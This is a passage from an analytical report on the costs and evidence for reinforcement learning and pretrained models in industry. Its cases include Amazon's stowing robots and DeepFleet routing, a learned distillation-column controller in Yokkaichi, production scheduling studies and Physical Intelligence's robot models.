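where N is the number of items stowed so far, T the time spent, p the chance that the next attempt will succeed, t₁ its duration if it succeeds and t₀ its duration if it fails. The software chooses the item, bin and motion with the highest expected rate. Decision trees, which are much simpler than neural networks, estimate p and the two durations from earlier attempts. During data collection, the robot tried an unusual choice up to 5% of the time, because records of only safe choices would not show which risks are worth taking.

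Hudson and colleagues compared the learned estimates with fixed rules by randomly assigning shelf units to one or the other. The robots handled 326 items an hour with the learned estimates and 307.6 with the fixed rules, a gain of 6%, although the paper's text gives about 7%. Both rates are well above the monthly average, perhaps because this test covered only one cell. The gain is useful but modest, and engineers have to collect new data whenever they change the robot's motions.

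#### The cost of a damaged item

The robot damaged items in only 0.24% of attempts, but that could cancel most of the labour savings. At an assumed $25 an hour for labour, stowing an item by hand costs 10.3 cents, while the person feeding three robots costs 3.7 cents per item, a saving of about 6.6 cents. If a damaged item costs an assumed $20, damage adds 5.7 cents for every item stowed successfully, which leaves less than a cent per item to pay for the robot. People damage items too, so the robot's extra damage cost is less than 5.7 cents. Hudson and colleagues agree that damage must stay very low for the system to be commercially viable. Some of the damage looks easy to prevent. For example, the gripper crushes some light boxes because it squeezes every item with the same force.

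Amazon has also dropped a system soon after announcing it. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinated several robotic arms, in October 2025. According to a February 2026 update to the page, Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations but will keep using the underlying technology.

### DeepFleet and the traffic on the warehouse floor

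Mobile robots bring the shelves to the stations, and hundreds of them may share a floor. In mid-2025 Amazon announced DeepFleet, a model that it said would cut its robots' travel time by 10%. It had just deployed its millionth robot. If robots spend half their working time travelling, a 10% cut would let about 5% fewer robots do the same work, or about 50,000 fewer in a fleet of that size.

*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, describes four versions of the model. Amazon trained them on records of robot movements in its warehouses, without reinforcement learning. The models learned to predict what the robots would do next, so they imitated traffic that Amazon's existing software had directed.

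The most accurate version learned from about five million robot-hours of data. For each robot, it uses the 30 nearest robots and the nearest objects and floor locations to predict whether the robot will move, turn, load, unload or wait. A simple program carries out these predicted actions on a virtual floor and makes a robot wait if another has already reserved the space ahead. Repeating these two steps produces a forecast of the next 60 seconds.

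Amazon tested the forecasts on seven days of traffic from seven floors that it had left out of the training. The predicted positions were off by an average of 8.7 metres, even after an adjustment for differences in timing. The forecast of overall congestion was much better. The paper measures congestion as

(actual travel time − travel time without interference) / actual travel time

If a trip takes 100 seconds and would take 80 without other robots in the way, congestion is 20%. The model's error was 3.4% of the true value, so its forecast here would be about 19.3% or 20.7%. A version that treated the floor as an image had a congestion error of 187%.

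An accurate forecast could help software steer robots around a jam before it forms, but these tests did not measure whether any robot arrived sooner, and the paper presents better routing as a future use. Amazon's announcement gives no baseline or method for the 10%, and Digital Commerce 360 (2025) describes it as an estimate. In August 2025 Amazon's Joey Durham wrote that "we still have a lot to figure out" (Durham, 2025, *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets*). The 10% is therefore better treated as a projection than a measured result.

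#### Learned routing and classical planning

Conventional route planners need no training. In *prioritized planning*, the planner assigns routes to the robots one at a time, and each route must avoid the places and times already reserved. This is fast, but an early robot's route can block a much better route for a later one. *Conflict-based search* first gives every robot its shortest route. When two routes collide, the program tries two alternatives, each barring a different robot from that place at that moment, and continues until no collisions remain. This method can find better solutions than prioritized planning, but the number of alternatives grows quickly on a crowded floor.

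According to the DeepFleet paper, methods like these were the most successful until recently. They often work very well with simplified robots but struggle at large scale when they must account for how real robots accelerate and turn. Some learned planners imitate conventional ones and then improve through reinforcement learning. The best recent systems use a trained network to guide a conventional search.

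The paper does not compare DeepFleet with any of these planners. A fair test would give each method the same floor, robots and orders, then measure completed deliveries and computing time. Amazon is still working on mathematical alternatives. *Lazy gas, hot gas, and a thousand robots* (Khan, 2026) treats routing as a problem of moving a whole distribution of robots to their destinations at the lowest total cost, and reports near-optimal routes at the scale of a full warehouse. Learned forecasts may prove useful for routing, but there is no good evidence yet that they should replace conventional planning.

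### Spreading one training cost over a fleet

As an illustration rather than an account of Amazon's spending, suppose a general stowing or picking system costs $6 million to develop, the same as ten engineers for two years. If each robot handles 224 items an hour, the measured stowing rate, for 20 hours a day and 350 days a year, it handles about 1.57 million items a year.

| Robots using the system | Items per year | Development cost per item, if recovered in one year |
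|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 million | $3.83 |
| 10 | 15.7 million | 38 cents |
| 100 | 157 million | 3.8 cents |
| 1,000 | 1.57 billion | 0.4 cents |

At the labour saving of 6.6 cents per item estimated above, a firm would need about 58 robots to recover the development cost in a year, not counting the price of the robots. If damage reduced the saving to 0.9 cents, the firm would need more than 400. A small warehouse could not justify developing such a system alone, but it might buy one from a supplier that spreads the cost over many customers. Amazon would need about 7,100 robots working at the same rate to handle 80% of its 14 billion yearly stows, and development would cost it about a twentieth of a cent per item in the first year.

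Training costs even less per robot for routing software. The DeepFleet paper estimates that training a larger model, with about a billion parameters, would take 10²² operations. At the H100 speed and price used earlier, that is about 6,900 GPU-hours and $14,000, or 1.4 cents per robot in a fleet of a million. Amazon does not have to pay for practice runs because the training data come from robots that were already working, but it still pays for engineers and for storing and preparing the data.

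Development continues after the robots start work because products and packaging keep changing. An assumed $1 million a year for new data and retraining would add 0.6 cents per item with 100 robots, but 64 cents with one. Robots with the same software would probably also share its faults, such as damaging books during insertion, which accounted for 14% of all damage in the stowing trials. The operator would have to develop a correction only once, but would need to test it on a few robots before sending it to the rest.

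## Chemical columns and production schedules: learned control of a process

Reinforcement learning can also adjust valves or choose the next job in a queue, using equipment a plant already owns. The best-documented case is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a learned controller has been in regular use for more than four years. The evidence for production scheduling is weaker, because most of it comes from simulations and the results depend heavily on which conventional method the researchers compared against.

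### Two valves in Yokkaichi

The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Its heat comes from steam and waste heat. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or a sudden change in temperature could upset the balance.

Conventional control already ran most of the process. The standard method, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, sets a valve according to the error e, the gap between the target and the measured value:

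valve setting = K₁ · e + K₂ · (sum of past errors) + K₃ · (rate of change of e)

Engineers tune the three constants K. Advanced process control (APC) adds a mathematical model that predicts how the process will respond and adjusts the PID targets. Plant staff interviewed for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* had tried and failed to automate the two valves with APC and the plant's main control system.

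In January and February 2022, the control-system maker Yokogawa and the plant's owner, JSR, let a reinforcement-learning program run the column for 35 days. Operators only had to monitor it, and all the butadiene met the required standard, according to Yokogawa (2022). That April, JSR's synthetic-rubber business became ENEOS Materials, which agreed to officially adopt the program in March 2023. An ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that it had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article that reports the talk, *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

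### Learning from 30 trials

The program uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. FKDPP is probably not deep RL, because the method it extends uses kernels instead of a deep neural network. A kernel k measures how similar two situations are. The program estimates the value of a new situation x from the situations xᵢ that it has already recorded:

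V(x) ≈ Σ wᵢ · k(x, xᵢ)

Training adjusts the weights wᵢ, so similar situations get similar values. The method also keeps each new policy close to the previous one, which helps when data are scarce.

"Factorial" refers to splitting up the choice of action. Ten valves with five possible movements each have almost ten million combinations, but a program that can consider each valve separately has only 50 movements to evaluate. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) used a related algorithm with this approach to control a whole simulated plant in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*.

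Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, tested the parent method on three connected water tanks. The program controlled a valve above the top tank and had to bring the bottom tank to 30% full. Every two seconds it changed the valve opening by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 percentage points and received the reward

R = 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|)

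Learning took 30 trials of 200 actions each, or about four hours including the time needed to empty the tank.

| Controller | Time to settle | Average level after settling |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 s | 29.96% |
| Learned, one set of readings per action | Did not settle reliably | – |
| Learned, four sets of readings per action | 82 s | 31.36% |

The learned controller settled much faster but stayed slightly above the target, probably because a level of 31.36% still earns 95% of the maximum reward. The PID controller overshot the target before settling. Its constants came from a tuning rule published in 1942 that is known for causing overshoot, so more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap between the two controllers.

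The small number of trials also depends on the knowledge engineers build in. Hiroaki Kanokogi, a co-inventor of FKDPP, told Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that Yokogawa's knowledge of plant control drastically reduced the calculations needed.

### Six months of advice before control

The Yokkaichi project took 18 months, and most of that time went into making sure the program was safe:

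1. The program learned on a simulated column, which engineers built from the plant's design information and operating data.
2. Engineers checked its decisions against past and live data. If they could not explain its behaviour or saw no clear energy benefit, they trained it again.
3. For six months the program only gave advice. Operators reviewed each recommendation and entered the valve settings they accepted.
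4. The program then controlled the valves directly, within fixed limits. The plant's alarms and automatic safety blocks remained active, and operators could return to normal control at any time.

An operator has time to check a valve setting that changes every 15 minutes, but the advice stage would be hard to copy in robot insertion, where a policy acts ten times a second. Even with that time to check, several operators phoned a member of the plant's staff during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the program, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

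The long preparation seems to be normal. A Yokogawa consultant said in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) that a deployment takes one to two years, although the algorithm needs only about 30 trials. Neuromeka's soldering station used 41 minutes of recordings but took a year to develop.

It is less clear how well the controller works after changes to the plant. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the same model could stay in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. The company later said that a new, more stable version went into use after the shutdown in early 2022. Both can be true if the old model still worked or if the first statement refers to another shutdown, but the two accounts are weak evidence that the controller never needs retraining.

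### Why a small gain can pay

The main reported benefit is a 40% reduction in steam use and the related CO2 emissions compared with manual control. Yokogawa's figure covers only the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's consumption. The failed attempts with APC suggest that conventional automation was difficult here, but not that it was impossible.

Neither company has published the project's cost. Four engineers working for 18 months at the $300,000 a year each assumed earlier would cost $1.8 million, or $450,000 for each of the four years the controller has run. At an assumed $30 per tonne of steam, the project would break even by saving 15,000 tonnes a year, or 1.7 tonnes an hour. A 40% cut would save that much if the operators had been using about 4.3 tonnes an hour, which is plausible for an industrial column.

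Labour matters much less here than in a robot cell. An adjustment every 15 minutes adds up to 35,000 a year. At one minute each and $25 an hour, the labour would cost less than $15,000.

Process control has three economic advantages over the robot projects. The column makes the same product for years, so changeovers are rare. The plant already has the valves, sensors and control system, so the learned controller is only an additional program. Even a small improvement is valuable because the flow is very large. Kanokogi puts the value of operations at large plants in the tens of millions of dollars a day. At $10 million a day, a saving of 0.1% would recover $1.8 million in six months.

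In a larger project, several FKDPP agents control the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa introduced them in three phases, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). Yokogawa (2025) reported initial savings of 10–15% in steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% in electricity, but the detailed evaluation was still in progress.

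### Choosing the next job in a concrete factory

Production scheduling also needs little new hardware, but the work changes with every order. Flood and Hill (2025), in *Simulation-Driven Reinforcement Learning vs. Search-Based Optimization*, simulated a factory that makes precast concrete walls, beams and stairs. Nearly every component is different, and the factory cannot make any in advance. Queues formed at the station that prepares the steel reinforcement, so the agent only had to choose which component that station should work on next.

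The agent is a small neural network that receives each waiting component's remaining processing time and spare time. In training, the simulator ran the same 20 components several times with partly random choices and kept the run with the smallest delays. The network learned to copy the choices in that run, and these steps were then repeated with new components.

Flood and Hill compared this agent with two others. The search agent started with a random choice and tried small random changes to it, using the orders actually waiting. The hybrid started with the trained agent's choice and searched for improvements. The table shows how much earlier each agent delivered the average component than a simple rule that always picks the component with the least time to spare. Times are in the simulation's arbitrary units.

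| Agent | Average improvement over the rule |
|---|---|
| Search, 1,000 steps | About 43 |
| Trained network | 151.0 |
| Hybrid | 154.6 |

The trained agent did much better than the search, but the search started from a random choice. It would probably have done better if it had started from the rule's choice.

The gain over the rule is also small compared with the total wait. An average order has 43 components, and each needs about 190 time units at the reinforcement station. Even with no backlog, the average component waits about 4,000 time units for others in its own order, so an improvement of 151 units is less than 4% of the wait. The simulated factory also receives about 18% more work than the station can handle, so the backlog tends to grow and the real percentage is probably lower.

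In such an overloaded factory, the rule amounts to serving the oldest order first. Another standard rule, shortest job first, gives the lowest possible average wait at a single machine when all the jobs are already there. Flood and Hill did not test it, so some of the network's gain may come from a preference for short jobs that needs no training. They also used the same 2,000 components to choose the best training round and to report the result, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it should.

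The trained agent can handle new component designs without retraining, which is valuable in a factory where designs rarely repeat. But in *Intelligent Control of Construction Manufacturing Processes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier study of the same problem, Flood and Flood expect that a new factory layout would require redeveloping the agent, whereas a search method would adapt easily.

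### An Opel cell where the old rules won

In *Production Cell Operation Optimization by Reinforcement Learning*, Pálvölgyi, Viharos and colleagues (2026) worked with Opel's plant in Szentgotthárd, Hungary, to simulate a cell in which two handling units move products between machines for processing and cleaning. They used a tougher baseline, the rules that the plant itself used.

Three of the four deep RL algorithms tested did not finish a single product in the benchmark. The exception was a version of PPO with *action masking*, which removes impossible actions, such as placing a product with a unit that is still busy, from the agent's options. Without a mask, the agents had to learn from penalties which of the 21 actions were possible at each moment.

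The best agent had even more help, because at each decision it could choose the action that the plant's rules recommended or one of two others. It still produced only 82% as much as the rules alone.

The reward was also a poor guide to output. The best agent appears to have earned an average reward of 59, compared with 41.5 under a mask based on the plant's rules, although it made fewer products. Pálvölgyi and colleagues say the work did suggest improvements to the rules. That may be the most useful result for the factory, since it can change a rule without running a neural network in production.

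### How good was the conventional method?

An agent can beat a weak rule without being worth its cost. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Optimization in Automation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2025) describes reinforcement learning for scheduling as better than traditional mathematical models but only competitive with simple rules. In process control, Zhu, Cui and colleagues found that their algorithm performed about as well as the best model-based control. *Benchmark study of reinforcement learning in controlling and optimizing batch processes* (Zhu, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) also found comparable performance, though the learned controllers needed less computing while they ran. Gains tend to be larger when the competing method is weaker. In a furnace test by Yokogawa (2023), the reinforcement-learning algorithm FKDPP settled in about 10 minutes and an automatically tuned PID controller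 in about 30, though an experienced engineer might have tuned the PID controller better.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, examined this problem in cloud computing. A controller had to decide how many copies of an online service to run as traffic changed. Too many copies waste money, and too few make the service slow or unreliable. The conventional rule aims to keep processors 70% busy:

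new number of copies = current number × (processor use in % ÷ 70), rounded up

Zhang and colleagues trained six deep RL algorithms, five times each, and tested them on six traffic patterns. The rule cost less than every algorithm that kept the service working acceptably. One algorithm cost less than the rule, but only because it always ran a single copy of the service, which could not handle most of the traffic.

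The table compares the rule with PPO and SAC, the two algorithms from the 22-task insertion study. It shows the average number of service failures per simulated hour and the extra cost compared with the rule.

| Traffic | Rule | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes, used in training | 10.8 | 12.6 (+13%) | 1.9 (+28%) |
| Irregular bursts | 30.0 | 13.7 (+24%) | 8.1 (+48%) |
| One sudden spike | 15.0 | 19.1 (+43%) | 18.9 (+86%) |

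According to the abstract, the best agents also beat the rule on sudden spikes, but in the paper's results every agent had more failures in those cases, on average, than the rule did.

PPO could still be worth its cost for bursty traffic. If an hour of computing costs $100 under the rule, PPO costs $24 more and prevents about 16 failures, so it pays when a failure costs more than about $1.50. But setting the rule to aim for 56% processor use instead of 70% should also prevent some of these failures, at roughly 25% higher cost. Zhang and colleagues tested only the 70% setting, a common default, so even their "calibrated" rule was not tuned to each kind of traffic. The agents were also at a disadvantage because they trained for only 50,000 steps on a single traffic pattern.

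Factories can adopt the cloud comparison's test method more safely than its result. A manufacturer should tune its existing rule before paying for an agent, then compare the two at equal cost, over several training runs and under conditions the agent was not trained on. The cloud rule works well partly because processor use shows almost immediately whether the service needs more capacity, and another copy is easy to add. A factory cannot add a machine in 15 seconds, and one poor choice of job can delay others for hours. The Yokkaichi operators had no single measurement that showed how to set both valves, so a simple rule had much less information to use.

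## Pretrained robot models: adapting one model to many tasks

Most of the systems described so far learned a single job from scratch. Some companies instead train one large model on many robots and tasks, then adapt it to each customer's job. Physical Intelligence, founded in 2024 by former Google DeepMind researchers and academics, has published detailed results for this approach. Its adapted models now pack orders in warehouses, but they still need further training for each job and help from people when they get stuck.

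### From a written instruction to joint movements

The company's π0.6 is a vision-language-action model with two connected parts. The larger part is Gemma 3, a network with 4 billion parameters that had already learned from images and text. The smaller part has 860 million parameters and produces the robot's motions. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how the model controls a pair of arms:

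1. The model receives pictures from three cameras, the positions of the joints and grippers, and an instruction such as "make me an espresso".
2. The larger part puts the next step into words, for example "pick up the coffee cup".
3. The smaller part calculates a short sequence of joint angles and gripper commands, at 50 per second.

The smaller part learns by *flow matching*. During training, the program mixes each recorded motion with random noise:

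mixture = η · recorded motion + (1 − η) · noise

where η is a number between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the motion. To control the robot, it starts from pure noise and removes the predicted difference in small steps until only a motion is left. This helps when a task has several good solutions. If half the operators grasp a shirt by the left sleeve and half by the right, a network that learned the average would reach for the middle, while flow matching can choose one sleeve.

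A model of this size is slow and fairly expensive to run. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) report in a revised version of *π∗0.6* that each calculation takes 100–150 milliseconds on an H100. The arms need at least five commands in that time, so the model has to plan several at once. An H100 costs $2 an hour at the price used earlier, compared with $3 an hour for a simple robot arm. Several robots might be able to share an H100, however.

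Pretraining used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, and images and text from the web. Developers then *fine-tune* the model, or continue training it, on demonstrations of the new job. The number of demonstrations they need varies widely. The Siemens packaging project described earlier recorded more than 3,400 demonstrations and still fell short of expectations.

### Practice after the demonstrations

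A model that only copies demonstrations is unlikely to work faster or more reliably than the people who recorded them. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence presented π∗0.6, a version of π0.6 that also learns from its own attempts through reinforcement learning.

Like HIL-SERL, the method combines demonstrations, practice and an operator's corrections. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every time step, with a large penalty at the end of a failed attempt, so a quick success scores highest.

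A second network learns to predict V, the total reward still to come. In a successful attempt, V is minus the number of steps left. The training program uses V to calculate the *advantage* of a short series of actions:

A = rewards during the actions + V afterwards − V before

Suppose the network predicts that a task will take another 100 steps, and ten steps later it predicts another 70. The advantage is −10 − 70 + 100 = 20, so the actions saved 20 steps. If it instead predicts another 95, the advantage is −5.

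The program adds the words "Advantage: positive" to the model's input for actions above a chosen threshold and "Advantage: negative" for the others. It always labels human corrections as positive. The model trains on all the recordings, good and bad, and learns how the two kinds of action differ. When the robot is working, the input always includes "Advantage: positive".

PPO, the method used to train OpenAI Five, is hard to use here because it needs the probability of each action, which flow matching does not readily provide. Amin and colleagues tried an adapted version of PPO on T-shirt folding, and it did much worse than their own method.

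| Task | Time limit | Success after practice | Effect on successes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | Over 90% | Up 50% after two rounds |
| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | Under 90% | More than doubled |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | Over 90% | More than doubled |
| Fold, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 s | About 90% for folding and labelling | Doubled after the second round |
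| Fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 200 s | 97% | – |

Practice also roughly halved the failure rate for espresso and varied laundry. The T-shirt robots improved without any human corrections, which is good evidence that a model can learn from its own attempts. On the boxes, however, the first round of practice lowered the number of successes per hour, and only the second raised it.

The espresso robot also worked for 13 hours without stopping, and another robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. A third assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These runs show that the robots can work for long periods, but the counted trials are better evidence of reliability. If every espresso took the full 200 seconds, the robot could make 234 attempts in 13 hours, and at a 90% success rate it would fail about 23 times.

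#### What the practice cost

The box task used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds. Each attempt lasted at most ten minutes, so all 1,920 took up to 320 hours. Amin and colleagues report that a round used about 200 H100 GPU-hours on average, with a range of 20 to 520.

| Two rounds of practice on boxes | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Two robot arms, up to 320 hours at $3 per arm | $1,920 |
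| One person to reset, label and correct, at $7.25 an hour | $2,320 |
| 400 GPU-hours at $2 | $800 |
| Total | $5,040 |

The total leaves out the cost of engineers and the first demonstrations, but it already exceeds the $3,000 per changeover assumed for the trained cell in the break-even example. If an engineer had to supervise all of the practice at $150 an hour, that would add $48,000.

The remaining failures could matter more than the cost of practice. At a 10% failure rate, the robot would fail on 10,000 of 100,000 boxes, which would cost $50,000 at $5 per failure. Boxes are a favourable case, though, because the robot mostly failed by running out of time. If a worker paid $25 an hour could finish each box in a minute, each failure would cost about 42 cents, or about $4,200 in total.

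### Warehouse and laundry work in 2026

Two of Physical Intelligence's customers, Ultra and Weave, use remote staff to deal with their robots' failures. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, and Weave's fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. Physical Intelligence (2026) published both companies' accounts of this work in February. The comparisons in those accounts used versions of π0.6 fine-tuned on demonstrations, so they do not show what the reinforcement learning in π∗0.6 would add.

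One of Ultra's robots packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. According to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), Ultra's robots packed 165 items an hour, and Weave's worked without help 92% of the time.

If Ultra's autonomy figure is also a share of time, the robot needed help for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. At $25 an hour for a remote helper, that would cost 0.5 cents per item. One person could in theory look after 27 such robots, but in practice fewer, because several robots would sometimes need help at once. Not every kind of job can be handled this cheaply, because a remote helper cannot repair some errors, such as a bent connector pin.

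A highly autonomous robot can still do poor work, for example by packing the wrong item without asking for help. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robot systems, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring task performance and the need for human help separately. They warn that withholding help to raise autonomy can make a robot less safe or leave its task unfinished.

In October 2026 Physical Intelligence released a test version of a service that lets other companies fine-tune its models. Customers upload demonstrations, and Physical Intelligence trains the model and runs it on its own computers. One early user, Almond, spent four days developing a model for removing rough edges from spacers. Another, Actor, used an adapted model to load a dump truck with a wheel loader at a commercial site in Utah. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) also reports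 that some users had network problems, which could stop a robot that depends on a remote computer.

### Sharing the cost of pretraining

Physical Intelligence argues on economic grounds that robot makers should not each have to build their own controllers, data systems and models. It compares its service to the language models that software developers already use over the internet. In October it argued that construction, surgery and warehouse automation each need an entire company, and that solving the basic problem separately for every application would be impossible. Ultra makes the related claim that its robots improve with more data instead of more engineering hours.

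The argument amounts to a simple sum:

cost of a new task = pretraining cost ÷ number of tasks that share it + adaptation + integration and testing

The first term can become very small, but only with many users. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company wants to raise at least $1 billion. If it spent $1 billion on shared models, the cost would be $100,000 for each of 10,000 tasks or $1,000 for each of a million. Investors may accept losses for years, so early customers might pay much less than their share.

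Recording the data is probably a small part of that cost. Even 50,000 hours of demonstrations would cost about $360,000 at $7.25 an hour. Research staff, robots and computing probably cost far more.

There is already some demand for this kind of software. Dina reports that Skild AI's annualized revenue passed $100 million in September, though Bloomberg's sources say its rival Physical Intelligence has no revenue yet.

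Sharing a model works best if one customer's data helps another. Adding Weave's own recordings to π0.6's pretraining halved the number of times Weave's staff had to step in and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%, but this shows only that Weave's data helped Weave. Better evidence for sharing comes from π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026 (Deep Tech Week, *Physical Intelligence*). MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that the model folded clothes with two industrial arms, although all its folding demonstrations came from much smaller robots. It had used the industrial arms for other jobs.

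### Can one model replace the specialists?

π0.7 is also the strongest evidence against the need for a separate model for each task. According to the website Live in the Future, it matched Physical Intelligence's own specialist models at making coffee, folding laundry and assembling boxes. A customer could then use one model for several jobs.

But part of π0.7's training data came from robots running earlier policies. If that data includes the specialist models' practice runs, which seems likely, the general model benefited from task training that the company had already paid for. Such training is still worth sharing because other customers with the same task would not have to repeat it, though a manufacturer with an unusual connector would gain less.

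Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes, where its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour.

The comparison is strong evidence that broad training data helps robots work in new places. But 56% is much lower than the 90% that π∗0.6 reached on most of its tasks. Physical Intelligence tested π∗0.6 in the same settings where it had practised, and the two tests used different tasks, so the gap is weak evidence of which company has the better model. The gap does fit the general pattern that robots do better on jobs they have practised.

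### How ready are these models for factories?

*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, published in March 2026 by researchers at Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, is the broadest assessment so far. It rated 324 pretrained models against 149 criteria, including safety, response time, perception and the cost of integration. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and most were strong in one area and weak in others.

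A language model made the 48,276 judgements, and the researchers checked its method against expert opinions. They designed the procedure to be conservative, so models probably lost points for features that their developers had not described. Many of the 324 models were research projects that nobody had tried to turn into a product. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that these models still lack some of what a factory needs than that they cannot do the work. A system integrator could supply some of the missing parts, such as safety equipment, for its usual fee.

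The survey divides robot control into five levels, from fixed programs to general models that can do a new job from an instruction alone. The fourth level covers pretrained models that developers can adapt with little engineering. π∗0.6 arguably belongs there, although it needs hundreds of practice attempts per task, which is a lot of work for a small production run.

#### The connector challenge

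Intrinsic's 2026 cable-handling competition is a more direct test on a factory task. The Alphabet-owned company invited teams to automate the wiring of server trays. Yadu's *AI for Industry Challenge* describes work ranging from inserting different connectors to handling whole cables. Intrinsic says about 5,000 developers took part.

Intrinsic's *Unlocking the value of physical AI for manufacturing* reports that 31 teams advanced from simulation to the next phase, where they used the company's software and vision model, that ten reached the final on the real robot cell, and that the top five shared $180,000.

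Voigt and Haddadin report that nine of the ten best teams combined learned vision with conventional force control. In such a system, a network finds the connector and the port in the camera images, and an ordinary program pushes the connector in while limiting the force. Voigt and Haddadin have an interest in this count because it supports their own method, but the accounts of two less successful attempts support the same conclusion.

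One entrant adapted π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model that had also done poorly on Neuromeka's motor line. According to the forum post *My first Results*, the adapted model had not yet plugged in any connectors, even in simulation. Another entrant worked alone and tried both hand-written programs and imitation learning. Robotics Handbook's *Intrinsic AI Challenge* reports that the system scored 286 out of 300 when given exact positions. The entrant had too little data for imitation learning, and the real-world evaluation was much harder.

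The competition may not have been a fair test of pretrained models. Only 14% of participants worked in robotics, and few teams could have matched Physical Intelligence's practice on real robots. But many manufacturers have similarly limited robotics experience, so the result is quite relevant to them.

The same combination of learned vision and conventional motion planning won a packing contest in 2025. The winner, a Carnegie Mellon University robotics group called ICL, succeeded in more than 90% of tasks. The group had access to the contest's equipment for only three days beforehand and adapted its vision networks with one hour of training on a laptop.

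Pretrained models could also make conventional automation cheaper without controlling the robot themselves. One team in Intrinsic's challenge tested whether people with no robotics expertise could get useful results by supervising a coding agent. In a comment on *AIC Qualification Phase Results & Advancing Teams*, the team suggested that such agents could transform conventional robot programming. If so, hand-engineered automation would also become cheaper to change, and a trained policy would have to save more to be worth its cost.

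### Why jobs still need their own training

Luo and colleagues' connector policy, Neuromeka's soldering controllers and AgiBot's tablet robots all achieved results above 99%, but they needed training for their specific tasks. None of the pretrained models described so far has achieved this on a job it had not trained on.

Physical Intelligence's latest results also depend on training for each task, though from a better starting point. To reach 97% success with one T-shirt that always started in the same position, π∗0.6 used two rounds of 600 attempts, or up to 67 hours of robot time. In December 2025 the company again used fine-tuning to solve a set of very difficult manipulation tasks. With its October service, customers collect demonstrations, train the model, test the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next.

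Pretraining can reduce this work. Almond got its first usable model in four days, and that much labor would cost $4,800 for one engineer at $150 an hour. Physical Intelligence gives no failure rate for the job, so it is hard to say how much more training the robot would need on a production line.

General knowledge also leaves out much of what a particular job requires. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot can recognize a new cup without knowing how to grip it, and that one arm may be unable to make a motion that another can. Inserting a connector can depend on a few tenths of a millimetre and on forces that a camera cannot measure.

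Each adapted model also needs its own validation. Confirming a failure rate below 0.1% would require 3,000 trials without a failure. Those trials would take 18 hours at Ultra's packing rate of 165 items an hour, or 500 hours for a box that takes ten minutes. Physical Intelligence plans to update its models often, and a customer who adopts a new version would have to repeat at least some of these tests.

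## When training for one task pays: the cases in one calculation

Neuromeka's motor line and the insertion robots have enough published data for a rough payback calculation. Most other cases lack at least one necessary number, usually the hours engineers spent. The table uses the same computing prices as before, and many of its costs are estimates.

| Case | Source of experience | Computing cost | Robot and human time | Reliability | Response to change | What shares the cost |
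|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Self-play | $3.6–7.6 million | No robot; staff hours unknown | Won 99.4% of public games | Over 20 alterations by engineers in ten months | 7,257 public games |
| KataGo | Self-play | $23,000 | No robot; staff hours unknown | Matched a strong earlier program | Rules of Go stayed the same | All its users, number unknown |
| Rubik's Cube hand | Simulation | Up to $1.2 million | Unknown | 20% on the hard cube | Earlier policy did much worse after repairs to the hand | One laboratory |
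| Insertion, deep RL | 500 real trials per run | About 2 cents of electricity | Up to 42 minutes of robot movement, 20 minutes of staff time per run | 46.2% on average | New training for each part | Nothing; research only |
| Insertion, structured method | 160 real trials per run | Under 1 cent of electricity | Up to 13 minutes of robot movement, 25 minutes of staff time per run | 249 of 250 industrial runs | Under an hour of learning per part | Production volume unknown |
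| AgiBot tablet line | Practice away from the line | Unknown | Four months to production; training hours unknown | 99.99% of tasks, as reported | Retraining time unknown | Eight robots |
| Neuromeka motor line | 41 minutes of recordings | Unknown | One year of development | 106 of 108 motors | No published test on another motor | One station, later copied to a second |
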